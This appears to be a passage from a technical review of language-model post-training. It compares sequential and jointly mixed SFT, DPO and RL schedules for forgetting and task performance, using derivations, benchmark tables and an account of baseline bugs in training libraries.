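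The large difference in win rate is odd as evidence of forgetting. The sequential run ended with preference training, so it should have done well on prompts from the preference data. A likely explanation is that DPO weakened the detailed style learned from the GPT-4 examples, and that the judge preferred that style. In one sample from the paper, a user asks what goes in a tackle box. The sequential model answers in 23 words of fragments, including a joke about a gummy bear, while Mix gives a numbered list of ten items. If this sample is typical, the win rate does reflect a loss of behavior learned in SFT, but the judge may also have favored longer answers.

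Experiments with the smaller Pythia-1B model show the influence of the last stage more directly. When DPO came first, the sequential models ended up biased toward the SFT objective, even with five epochs of DPO and only one of SFT. When SFT came first, they had the better DPO loss and did comparably or worse on SFT.

Mix took up to 53% longer than sequential training on Pythia-1B and up to 58% longer on Llama-3-8B, while the alternating methods added little time. Fernando and colleagues also object that mixing needs memory for two sets of intermediate calculations, which InstructGPT's developers avoided. In outcome RL, the model also generates responses before each update, so an imitation gradient would probably increase total training time by a smaller percentage.

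To save computation, MAXRIGHT can recompute and compare the two losses only every $k$ steps. In between, it updates the recorded loss for the objective it is training and keeps an old value for the other, so the other objective can get worse undetected. With $k = 1{,}000$ on Pythia-1B, the model swung back and forth between the objectives and drifted away from a good compromise. The main experiments used $k = 10$. For a staged pipeline that switches when a behavior falls below a threshold, the interval between checks matters as much as the threshold.

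All this evidence comes from DPO, which is not on-policy RL because it keeps training on previously collected responses even as the model moves away from them. According to *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, running off-policy DPO for too long can make even the desired responses less likely. Outcome RL learns from fresh samples, and Chen and colleagues found that it caused less forgetting than SFT on the abilities they measured. The sequential baseline may therefore overstate how much on-policy RL would erase after SFT. The conflict over a shared parameter can still arise, because it doesn't depend on where the responses come from.

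### How RL raises the SFT loss

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) analyze RL itself in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*. They assume that SFT has worked perfectly, so the model $\pi_S$ reproduces the distribution of the examples, and that RL uses the same prompt distribution as SFT. The optimum of RL with a KL penalty toward $\pi_S$ is then the reward-weighted distribution introduced earlier, $\pi_R = \pi_S\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over samples from $\pi_S$.

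Taking the negative logarithm gives the loss of the RL model on a single example:

$$-\log\pi_R(y\mid x) = -\log\pi_S(y\mid x) - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \log Z(x)$$

Averaging over the examples turns the left side into the SFT loss after RL and the first term on the right into the SFT loss before it. The rest is the increase:

$$C(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big]$$

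By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so $C(\beta)$ cannot be negative. It is zero only when all of $\pi_S$'s responses to a prompt earn the same reward.

Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. Then

$$C(1) = \log\frac{e+1}{2} - \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.12$$

in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. RL raises the better response from 50% to 73%, and the SFT loss rises from 0.69 to 0.81. A weaker penalty has a much larger effect, with a rise of 4.3 nats at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 16 at $\beta = 0.03$.

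The increase equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\|\pi_R)$, averaged over prompts. This is the divergence that *RL's Razor* uses to predict forgetting, with the SFT model as the starting point. But Niu and colleagues' calculation treats each prompt separately, so RL on mathematics problems would leave answers to dangerous requests unchanged. In a real network, prompts share parameters, as they do in Fernando and colleagues' example, so RL on mathematics problems can also change whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

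### Whether a higher loss means lost behavior

How the two responses differ determines whether the increase in SFT loss is a degradation of what SFT achieved, which is how Niu and colleagues describe it. Suppose both responses contain the approved plan, but only one reaches the right answer. RL makes the right answer more common and the SFT loss rises, but every response still contains a plan. At $\beta = 0.1$ the loss rises by 4.3 nats, close to the 4.5 nats in the earlier example, where 99% of fresh samples lacked a plan.

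The increase in loss limits how much damage is possible. Any change in how often the model plans adds to the divergence, and the total can't be smaller than that contribution. If SFT left a model planning in 99% of its responses and the loss then rose by 0.12 nats, planning could have fallen to about 85% at worst. A small increase is therefore reassuring, but someone has to read the samples after a large one.

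The assumption that the model fits the SFT data perfectly also matters, because developers often filter that data for correct answers and the trained model still makes mistakes. Suppose every example is correct, the model after SFT is correct 80% of the time, and RL rewards correctness with $\beta = 1$. RL then raises the probability of a correct response to 92% and lowers the SFT loss by 0.14 nats, moving the model toward the examples. Whether the loss rises or falls depends on whether the examples earn less or more reward than the model's own responses, so the model can still forget an approved plan if following it lowers accuracy.

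To test the prediction, Niu and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-0.6B on CoLA, a dataset of 10,657 English sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. They ran about 1,000 steps of SFT, then about 300 steps of GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. The SFT loss on test data jumped when RL began and ended above that of the original base model. They report the loss for this run but not the accuracy, and loss can rise even when accuracy improves. A model that gives every correct label a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.22. If RL made it right on 85% of sentences but 99.9% confident in every answer, its loss would be about 1.04, because it would give the correct label a probability of only 0.1% on the sentences it got wrong.

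### SFT after RL

For the reverse order, Niu and colleagues state that a later SFT stage lowers the reward that RL achieved. They assume that SFT moves the model by at least some minimum KL divergence $a$. They also assume that the RL model sits at a peak of the reward, with enough curvature that moving away costs at least $\kappa$ per unit of divergence:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_R) - \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_R)\big]$$

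where $J$ here is the expected reward without the KL penalty. The loss of reward is then at least $\kappa a$. Most of the conclusion is already in the assumption about curvature, which the proof doesn't derive. It fails whenever a prompt has two equally good responses, because a model can move between them without losing any reward.

RL with a KL penalty generally stops short of the maximum reward. In the two-response example, it gives the correct response a probability of 73%, and SFT on only the correct samples would raise that further. DeepSeek-R1's mathematics and programming scores similarly rose after its second SFT stage, although that stage also added other data.

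A weaker result in the same paper needs no assumption about curvature. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$ and SFT moves the model by an average divergence of at most $B$, the expected reward can rise by at most $R\sqrt{2B}$. The proof bounds change in both directions, so the same limit applies to a fall. With $R = 1$ and $B = 0.02$, SFT can lower the expected reward by at most 0.2. A staged pipeline can thus protect RL's gains by keeping the divergence from each SFT stage small. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* offers some experimental support. It reports that a smaller learning rate greatly reduces the loss of general performance while keeping similar results on the target task.

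In the CoLA experiment, reward dropped sharply when SFT followed RL. Even when Niu and colleagues relaxed the grading to ignore differences in output format, the final model judged only about 67% of sentences correctly, compared with about 69% for the base model. This is surprisingly poor for SFT on correct labels. Roughly 70% of CoLA's sentences are labeled acceptable, so a model that always gave that answer would have done at least as well. The decline may be partly due to how this SFT stage was run, and we can't tell how common it is from a single small model on one task.

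### The same trade-off under joint mixing

Niu and colleagues conclude from these results that developers should treat SFT and RL as one joint optimization problem, but their theorem doesn't establish that joint mixing would do better. If $\pi_S$ matches the examples exactly, every other distribution has a higher SFT loss. A jointly trained model that earns more reward than $\pi_S$ must differ from it, so its SFT loss must be higher too.

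The two-response example makes the comparison exact. Replace the KL penalty with an imitation term on the same examples, and let $p$ be the probability of the better response. Joint mixing maximizes

$$p + \frac{\lambda}{2}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big]$$

At $\lambda \approx 0.85$ the maximum is at $p = 0.73$, the same model that RL with $\beta = 1$ produced after SFT, so it has the same average reward and an SFT loss 0.12 nats higher than that of $\pi_S$. Lowering $\lambda$ raises both the reward and the SFT loss, as lowering $\beta$ does.

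## What experiments show about forgetting

RL can erode behavior learned through imitation, SFT can overwrite behavior learned through RL, and training on a new task by either method can reduce performance on an old one. The case for joint mixing depends on the first kind of forgetting, but recent experiments on language models mostly measure the other two. The clearest examples of RL erasing imitated behavior come from older work on games and robotics.

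### Skills that disappear before they can earn a reward

In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to play Minecraft by imitating human players in about 70,000 hours of online video. They then used RL to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe, rewarding it for each item needed along the way. A KL penalty kept the model close to its pretrained version. Without the penalty, the model learned to collect logs and make planks, sticks and a crafting table, but got no further. Baker and colleagues suggest that it probably lost later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while it was still learning to chop wood. With the penalty, their best model made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes.

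The later skills were useful for the reward, but the model forgot them before it got far enough to use them. The model could forget how to refuse in a similar way if none of the RL prompts call for a refusal.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) studied forgetting in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. In one test, a simulated robot arm that could already do the last two of four tasks had to learn to complete all four in a row. Under plain RL, it forgot the last two while learning the first two. The researchers compared several remedies, including two imitation losses added to the RL updates. One trained the model to match its pretrained version in stored situations, and the other did so in situations the model reached itself. The second loss worked best in NetHack, a dungeon game, where it raised the best score for a neural model from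 about 5,000 points to over 10,000.

Both losses are forms of joint mixing with anchor data, so this is good evidence that joint mixing can protect behavior that plain RL would erase. Wołczyk and colleagues did not test alternating blocks of imitation and RL, which might have worked as well.

### How SFT can overwrite RL

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, studied forgetting in the opposite direction. They first tested how much of each method's parameter changes a model needs. When they discarded a random half of the gradient at every step, the final average on six reasoning benchmarks fell by 0.7 points for SFT and 4.2 for RL. When they instead trained models normally and then reversed a random half of the total change, the SFT model's score fell from 29.3 to 28.4 and the RL model's from 35.5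 to 29.9. SFT therefore makes many unnecessary changes, while RL depends on more of the changes it makes.

They also found that SFT moved the parameters much further than RL in every layer, and concluded that a later SFT stage can overwrite what RL learned. The difference may partly reflect the learning rates, which were $10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for RL in their main experiments and apparently also when they measured update size. With an optimizer like Adam, a tenfold higher learning rate can by itself produce a much larger change. The two tests that discarded updates used equal learning rates, so the finding about redundancy is better supported.

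Their method, MIFO, builds on ReLIFT's pattern of RL interrupted by short bursts of SFT, and limits what SFT can change in three ways:

- SFT uses only questions that the model answers correctly in at most one of eight attempts, with solutions from a stronger model.
- The loss covers only the 20% of tokens in each solution where the model is most uncertain, as measured by entropy.
- SFT leaves the half of the parameters that RL has changed most frozen, and the next RL block unfreezes them.

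To choose which parameters to freeze, MIFO keeps a running score for each block of weights $j$. After RL block $i$, the score is

$$\tilde C_i^j = \alpha\, C_{i-1}^j + (1-\alpha)\,\big\|\theta_{\text{end},i}^j - \theta_{\text{start},i}^j\big\|_2$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$, so recent RL changes count most. Only the scores of frozen blocks carry over to the next round.

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, interleaving alone averaged 34.0 across the six benchmarks. Restricting the loss to uncertain tokens raised the average to 39.2, freezing raised it to 38.4, and the two together raised it to 40.0. Freezing added only 0.8 points once the token filter was in place. The interleaving-only scores match ReLIFT's on every benchmark, so that baseline is probably the ReLIFT model, which learns only from questions it never solves. MIFO also includes questions solved once in eight attempts, which may explain some of the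 gain.

These results don't establish that freezing works by protecting what RL learned. Yuan and colleagues never measured a skill after RL and again after the following SFT block. They also didn't run MIFO with a random half of the parameters frozen, which would show whether it matters which half is frozen. In a separate test on SFT alone, discarding updates to the parameters that RL had changed most gave about the same score as discarding updates at random.

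The data savings are more convincing. On the 7-billion-parameter model, Yuan and colleagues report an average of 54.3 for MIFO and 54.1 for SRFT, although MIFO used 1.5% as much SFT data and 20.4% as much RL data. This difference in data favors SRFT.

MIFO's filters could prevent supervised training from restoring behavior the developer approved. If RL has cut the probability of opening with a plan to 1%, and only one other opening is possible, the entropy at that point is 0.06 nats, compared with 0.69 when the two are equally likely. Because the entropy is so low, the loss would probably skip the token that needs correcting. Like ReLIFT, MIFO also wouldn't correct a model that gets the answer right without planning.

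### Mixed and sequential SFT data

SFT stages can also interfere with each other. In *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (August 2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on two mathematics datasets, one with 421,000 short solutions without written-out reasoning and the other with 152,000 long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-V3.2. The sequential run trained on the short solutions and then the long traces, while the mixed run trained on both in a single stage.

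"Mixed" here refers to mixing two SFT datasets. Both runs made one pass over each dataset and then went through the same RL stage, so the experiment isolates the effect of order unusually well. It doesn't test adding imitation to RL updates, because RL came after SFT in both runs. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks.

| SFT data | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Long traces only | 46.8 | 54.6 |
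| Short solutions, then long traces | 45.9 | 49.2 |
| Both mixed together | 27.5 | 61.1 |

The mixed model started far behind because the two datasets used conflicting formats. It sometimes skipped its reasoning or opened several reasoning sections in one response. RL quickly made the format consistent, and accuracy rose with it. The mixed model ended up best, although a developer comparing the models before RL would have discarded it.

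Tang and colleagues attribute the sequential model's weaker final results to forgetting the short solutions during the second SFT stage. To test this, they gave both final models 100 problems from the short-solution dataset. The mixed model averaged 68.6% and the sequential model 59.2%, a gap of 9.4 points. But the mixed model led by more, 15.7 points, on the six competition benchmarks, which they had removed from the training data. It was better at mathematics in general, so its lead on familiar problems doesn't show that it remembered more. To measure forgetting, they would have needed to test the sequential model on the 100 problems before the second SFT stage as well.

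Forgetting also can't explain why the sequential model finished 5.5 points below the model trained only on long traces. If the second stage had erased the effects of the first, the two models should have finished with about the same score. The first stage seems to have made the model harder to improve with RL, although this didn't show in its score before RL.

The experiment also shows that RL can strengthen one behavior taught by SFT over another. The SFT data included both the short style and long reasoning, and the reward for correct answers favored long reasoning. This RL stage would probably have weakened the short style even if a developer had wanted to keep it for some requests.

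### Easy questions in vision-language models

Chen, Yu and colleagues, in *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026), compared a wider range of schedules on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text. They sorted benchmark questions by how often the original model answered them correctly. SFT on long reasoning helped with the hardest questions but lowered accuracy on the easiest, where the model tended to overthink. RL helped at every level, though less than SFT on the hardest questions.

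They then tried several ways to get both benefits, using about 34,000 training questions:

- SFT-then-RL ran four passes of SFT followed by GRPO.
- The interleaved schedule applied an imitation loss to questions that the model always failed and an RL loss to the rest.
- The progressive schedule gave the model all of an outside solution to each hard question at first, then shorter and shorter openings, until it was training by RL alone.
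- Data mixing collected correct answers from the RL-trained model, added long solutions for questions it always failed, and ran SFT on the result.

The table shows MathVision, which contains difficult mathematics, MMStar, where SFT did the most damage, and the average over all five benchmarks.

| Training | MathVision | MMStar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1 | 63.2 | 50.3 |
| SFT | 29.7 | 60.8 | 51.4 |
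| RL | 29.0 | 66.5 | 55.1 |
| SFT-then-RL | 29.3 | 60.9 | 51.4 |
| Interleaved | 29.2 | 64.3 | 53.6 |
| Progressive | 29.8 | 65.9 | 54.9 |
| Data mixing | 29.2 | 62.7 | 54.0 |

RL after SFT recovered almost none of the performance lost on MMStar, even though SFT-then-RL used more training than either method alone. Cutting SFT from four passes to one didn't help. The interleaved and progressive schedules avoided the loss, but neither beat plain RL on average.

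The long reasoning apparently persisted through RL so strongly that the researchers had to raise the response limit from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens to keep training stable. This persistence would be welcome if the long reasoning were a desired behavior.

The interleaved schedule worked only because it applied the imitation loss selectively. When the researchers applied the loss to every question, it dominated training, slowed reward growth and made responses much longer. They don't report trying a range of mixing weights, so a smaller weight might have avoided the problem.

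Data mixing resembles DeepSeek-R1's second SFT stage, and its result suggests that even a small amount of teacher data can do harm. Only about 13,000 of the 243,000 examples (5%) were long solutions. Yet the average response on MMStar grew from 187 tokens for the RL model to 1,999, while on MathVision it grew only from 514 to 637. The developers had added the long style for hard questions, but it spread to MMStar, where it lowered accuracy.

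Another experiment supports keeping prompts in RL that the model already handles well. When the researchers removed questions that the original model answered correctly eight times out of eight, average accuracy after RL fell from 55.1 to 52.8. Such questions give GRPO no reward signal, but the KL penalty still applies to them and keeps the model's answers from drifting. Removing them also shortened training, which may account for part of the drop. Still, the result suggests that, when a KL penalty is in use, including dangerous requests among the RL prompts is an easy way to preserve refusals, even if the model already refuses them in every sample.

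### Learning a new task after an old one

The closest to a direct comparison of joint and staged training is in *TSRL* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on one agent task, then trained it on a second and measured how well it could still do the first. The tasks were ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online store.

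Their method adds an imitation gradient only for situations where all eight sampled attempts fail, and reduces that gradient's weight to zero over the first 100 of 150 steps. They also tested joint mixing with a fixed weight, SFT-then-RL, LUFFY and Iterative-SFT. All figures are success rates in percent.

| Training on the second task | ALFWorld (old) | WebShop (new) | WebShop (old) | ALFWorld (new) |
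|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.4 | 2.8 | 64.3 | 24.2 |
| SFT | 69.3 | 18.3 | 29.4 | 64.2 |
| GRPO | 74.2 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
| SFT-then-RL | 70.3 | 60.2 | 58.7 | 84.3 |
| Joint mixing, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 70.5 | 71.3 | 58.7 | 82.3 |
| Joint mixing, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 70.1 | 71.2 | 58.2 | 82.6 |
| Iterative-SFT | 74.8 | 69.8 | 64.9 | 82.5 |
| LUFFY | 74.0 | 73.6 | 64.8 | 85.0 |
| TSRL | 75.5 | 74.5 | 68.3 | 85.2 |

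Mixing imitation into RL at a fixed weight caused as much forgetting in both directions as SFT-then-RL. Raising the imitation weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made almost no difference, possibly because the imitation gradient was already much larger than the RL gradient at 0.1. In that case, Adam would rescale the combined update to about the same size at either weight.

Iterative-SFT, LUFFY and TSRL caused almost no forgetting. Iterative-SFT's result fits the finding in *Retaining by Doing* that fresh samples cause little forgetting. LUFFY and TSRL use outside demonstrations, but these have less influence as the model begins to succeed. How much imitation continues after the model has learned a task seems to matter more here than whether imitation and RL share an update.

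Fu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to limit the total amount of imitation. For small changes around the starting model, they bound forgetting over $T$ updates by

$$\frac{T}{2}\left(\sqrt{C_{\text{RL}}}+\sqrt{C_{\text{SFT}}}\right)^2$$

Each $C$ adds up the squared sizes of that method's updates, giving more weight to parameters that matter for the old task. If the two $C$ values start out equal, cutting $C_{\text{SFT}}$ to a quarter lowers the bound by 44%. The bound doesn't depend on the order of the updates, so it gives no reason to prefer joint mixing to separate stages when the updates are the same size.

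SFT on demonstrations of household chores in ALFWorld cut success on WebShop, a shopping benchmark, from 64.3% to 29.4%, but the SFT-then-RL model scored 58.7%. If both runs used the same SFT stage, RL on household chores restored most of the lost shopping ability. That RL is unlikely to have taught shopping from scratch, so SFT may have suppressed the skill rather than erased it, perhaps by changing the format or style of the model's actions.

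The pattern held in most other tests, though RL alone sometimes lowered scores too. Training the smaller Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld with plain GRPO lowered its WebShop success from 54.9% to 49.7%, and TSRL lowered it to 49.9%. With a 32-billion-parameter model trained for web research, SFT-then-RL lowered the AIME 2024 score from 18.4 to 12.1, while TSRL lowered it only to 17.3. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points may be noise.

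All these runs used demonstrations of the new task, and none mixed in anchor examples from the old one. The results therefore show the harm that steady imitation of teacher data can do, but not how well anchor data would work.

### How directly the studies compare the schedules

| Study | Evidence of loss | Training that caused it | Schedules compared | Equal data and compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
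| Baker and colleagues | Later Minecraft skills | RL | RL with and without a KL term | No staged run |
| Wołczyk and colleagues | Pretrained game and robot skills | RL | Imitation during RL against plain RL | No staged run |
| Yuan and colleagues | Size of updates and final scores | SFT after RL | Interleaved against SFT-then-RL | No |
| Tang and colleagues | Problems from an earlier SFT dataset | Later SFT | Mixed against sequential SFT data | Yes |
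| *The Synergy Dilemma* | Accuracy on easy questions | SFT | Interleaved against SFT-then-RL | Same questions, more training for SFT-then-RL |
| Fu and colleagues | Success on an earlier task | Mainly SFT on a new task | Fixed-weight mixing against SFT-then-RL | Same task, different amounts of SFT |

The language-model studies consistently show that long or constant imitation of outside text can make a model lose earlier abilities, and that later RL may not restore them. Imitating only where the model fails does less damage in these studies. In the game and robotics studies, imitation instead protected old skills, because the targets came from an earlier version of the model.

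None of these studies compares joint mixing with repeated long stages of SFT and RL. The nearest comparisons use a single SFT-then-RL pass, and their results differ. In *TSRL*, fixed-weight mixing and SFT-then-RL retained equally little. In *The Synergy Dilemma*, the interleaved schedule kept 3.4 points more on MMStar than SFT-then-RL, but it applied imitation only to failed questions. Fernando and colleagues compared mixing against two long phases, but used DPO instead of outcome RL. Niu and colleagues had no joint run.

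## Whether mixing costs task performance

Mixing might make a model learn its tasks more slowly or less well, because the imitation term takes part of each update away from the reward. Several papers in 2025 nonetheless reported that methods blending a stronger model's solutions into RL scored higher on mathematics than SFT-then-RL. In April 2026, Limozin and colleagues traced much of that lead to software bugs that had weakened the SFT baselines, and found that SFT-then-RL came out ahead once the bugs were fixed.

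### What the 2025 papers reported

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which places an outside solution among the model's own samples. LUFFY averaged 50.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for SFT-then-RL and 45.5 for RL alone. Its lead over SFT-then-RL was wider on three tests outside mathematics, at 57.8 to 44.8. It also used 59% as many GPU-hours as SFT-then-RL, because the SFT models wrote very long responses, which slowed sampling during RL.

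Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, reported a larger lead in mathematics for their method, which adds an imitation loss to every batch. It scored 59.5 on five of the same benchmarks, against 54.5 for SFT-then-RL. Ma and colleagues reported an average of 52.6 for ReLIFT, which interrupts RL with single SFT updates, against 50.7 and 50.8 for two SFT-then-RL runs. These averages include MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. On the five mathematics benchmarks alone, ReLIFT led by about one point.

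Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, reported that their method, Prefix-RFT, beat SFT alone, RL alone and other mixed-policy methods. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) derives the SFT and RL gradients from one formula and uses it to build a training method, HPT. Limozin and colleagues group both methods with others presented as single-stage alternatives to SFT-then-RL.

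The simplest form of joint mixing did badly even in these papers. When Yan and colleagues added an ordinary SFT loss to RL, the model averaged 40.1, below both SFT alone (44.1) and RL alone. Fu and colleagues measured the effect of the imitation loss's weight more directly. SRFT normally multiplies this loss by at most 0.5, and by less when the model is uncertain. Fixing the weight at 1 lowered the average from 59.1 to 55.1.

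Ma and colleagues list 48.6 for RL with an SFT loss, but this figure deserves little trust. In that row, the average response lengths match the SFT model's on all six benchmarks, and three of the six accuracies also match, which suggests a copying error.

### Two bugs in the baselines

The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models that several SFT frameworks build on. It occurred when developers combined two common ways of saving memory:

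1. The training program splits a large batch into micro-batches that fit in GPU memory. It computes gradients for each micro-batch and is supposed to add them up before updating the model.
2. To free more GPU memory, the developer moves the optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes, to the computer's main processor.
3. The program dropped the gradients of intermediate micro-batches before they reached the relocated optimizer. It had processed those examples, but the model learned nothing from them.
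4. Training continued without an error message.

If, for example, only one of eight micro-batches reached the optimizer, the model would learn from an eighth of its data. Three passes over 46,000 solutions would train the model on about 17,000 examples instead of 138,000, and each update would be noisier because it used fewer examples.

The smaller bug was in OpenRLHF, a training framework. Suppose $D$ GPUs each process part of a batch, and GPU $k$ has $n_k$ tokens with a total loss of $S_k$. The correct average and the one that OpenRLHF computed are

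$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}} = \frac{\sum_k S_k}{\sum_k n_k}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{OpenRLHF}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_k \frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

If one GPU has 1,000 tokens and another has 7,000, each token on the first counts seven times as much as one on the second, so the error favored short solutions over long ones. Limozin and colleagues found that the DeepSpeed bug accounted for most of the lost performance and that fixing both bugs brought the results level with those from verl, an independently written framework.

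These bugs affected the separate programs used for SFT, so they weakened the baselines but not the new methods. Yan and colleagues ran SFT in OpenRLHF, and Huang and colleagues reused their SFT baselines. Ma and colleagues used Llama-Factory, which also relies on DeepSpeed, though they have not released their exact configuration. SRFT's baseline was weak for a different reason, because its learning rate was a tenth of that used in the other papers. The HPT paper gives too little detail about its SFT setup to tell whether the bugs affected its baseline.

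The table compares the published LUFFY baselines with corrected runs on the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The corrected SFT-then-RL column reports results from a short version with only 50 RL steps.

| Benchmark | SFT, published | SFT, corrected | SFT-then-RL, published | SFT-then-RL, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 22.2 | 33.6 | 25.8 | 37.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 22.3 | 28.2 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
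| AMC | 52.8 | 65.4 | 62.7 | 70.3 |
| MATH-500 | 82.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 91.7 |
| Minerva | 40.8 | 40.6 | 39.7 | 44.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 43.7 | 55.7 | 50.4 | 61.3 |
| Average | 44.1 | 52.2 | 48.2 | 55.6 |

The corrected SFT model, without any RL, beats LUFFY's published 50.1. The bugs may not explain the whole improvement, because training settings may also differ between the two sets of runs. But SFT alone gained 8.1 points, about four times LUFFY's original lead over SFT-then-RL.

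DeepSpeed's maintainers have since merged the fix. The bug could have affected other research too, because it was in general-purpose software.

### The corrected comparison

Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY and ReLIFT and took the scores for SRFT, HPT and Prefix-RFT from those methods' papers. Each Qwen score below is an average over six mathematics benchmarks, and each Llama score is an average over five. Compute is measured on Qwen, in units of $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations.

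| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 | 2.4 |
| SFT-then-RL, 500 RL steps | 57.0 | 43.7 | about 14.5 |
| SFT-then-RL, 50 RL steps | 55.6 | not reported | 3.6 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 16.2 | not reported |
| HPT | 52.7 | 21.5 | not reported |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8 | 15.6 | 8.8 |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 14.4 | 6.7 |

Prefix-RFT also trailed SFT-then-RL on Qwen and scored 17.0 on Llama.

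The figure of 14.5 for the full run is an estimate from the formula that Limozin and colleagues used for the short run, assuming the same average response length of 4,200 tokens. By this estimate, the best SFT-then-RL model used more than twice LUFFY's compute. The short run is stronger evidence of efficiency because it beat both rerun methods with roughly half of LUFFY's compute. Limozin and colleagues raised the RL learning rate fivefold so that 50 steps would be enough.

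On Qwen, SRFT comes closest to SFT-then-RL. The short SFT-then-RL run leads SRFT by 2.4 points across all six benchmarks, but by only 1.4 across the five that Fu and colleagues originally used, which exclude AIME 2025. A difference that small between separately run evaluations is weak evidence that one schedule is better.

On Llama, the gap is far too large for that kind of variation to explain. Part of it may still come from differences in setup, because the published papers used a different prompt template. Response limits may also matter. Ma and colleagues report 28.6 on MATH-500 for their own SFT run on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 68.4 for the corrected one. Their model's responses averaged 2,033 tokens on AIME 2024, suspiciously close to a limit of 2,048, so many may have been cut off before reaching an answer.

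### Why SFT first might help

Limozin and colleagues argue that outcome RL needs a model that already succeeds fairly often. On Llama, the SFT model started RL at about 60% of the available reward, while LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. Mixed-policy methods have to teach the model mathematics and refine that skill at the same time, while most of the model's own samples are still wrong.

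DeepSeek used SFT to avoid this same cold-start problem. LUFFY adds a correct outside solution to every group, but when all the model's own samples fail, the model can learn only from that outside solution.

The models also differed in how much imitation they received. SFT made three passes over 46,000 solutions, for a total of 138,000 training examples, while LUFFY used 64,000 in total and ReLIFT about 8,800. Limozin and colleagues also gave SFT a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 50 times their default rate for RL. A mixed update with a single learning rate can't use such a high rate for demonstrations without also using it for RL. SFT-then-RL may therefore have performed better partly because its model learned the demonstrations more thoroughly. To isolate the effect of the schedule, a researcher would have to give both models the same number of demonstrations and let the mixed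 run use a higher learning rate for imitation.

More SFT doesn't always leave a model better prepared for RL. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters and compared their scores before and after RL. For one Llama model, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. Eight passes over the same SFT data produced a better model than two passes after SFT, but a worse one after RL. Short, easy examples raised SFT scores quickly but left less room for RL to improve the model.

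In one set of runs on a Qwen3 model, SFT substantially raised the score before RL, but longer SFT led to worse performance after RL. A high score before RL therefore doesn't guarantee a good final result. Kang and colleagues found two better predictors: the model's loss on held-out reasoning examples, which rises when SFT has overfitted, and how often the model solves a problem at least once in many attempts.

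### Learning which imitation helps

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, compared the schedules on three smaller models. They trained on 8,500 competition problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, using verl, the framework that Limozin and colleagues used as an independent check. The fixed-weight run simply mixes the SFT and RL objectives jointly. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

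| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 27.9 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| RL alone | 32.2 | 21.8 | 42.9 |
| SFT-then-RL | 32.2 | 18.9 | 45.5 |
| Fixed-weight mixing | 29.4 | 20.0 | 40.1 |
| LUFFY | 32.4 | 21.9 | 44.0 |
| SRFT | 31.1 | 19.0 | 39.8 |
| CHORD | 32.5 | 20.8 | 45.9 |
| BRIDGE | 36.0 | 24.7 | 49.9 |

Fixed-weight mixing scored 1.8 to 2.8 points below RL alone on every model. This is the most consistent evidence that imitating a teacher at every step can lower task performance. SFT-then-RL beat fixed-weight mixing on both Qwen models but not on Llama, where it also scored below RL alone. CHORD, which adjusts the imitation weight during training, scored close to SFT-then-RL on the Qwen models and beat it on Llama. Much of the drop in performance therefore depends on how the developer sets the weight.

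BRIDGE, their own method, tries to keep only the imitation that helps RL. It adds a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights $w$, to the main weights $\theta$. At each step, the main weights take a mixed update:

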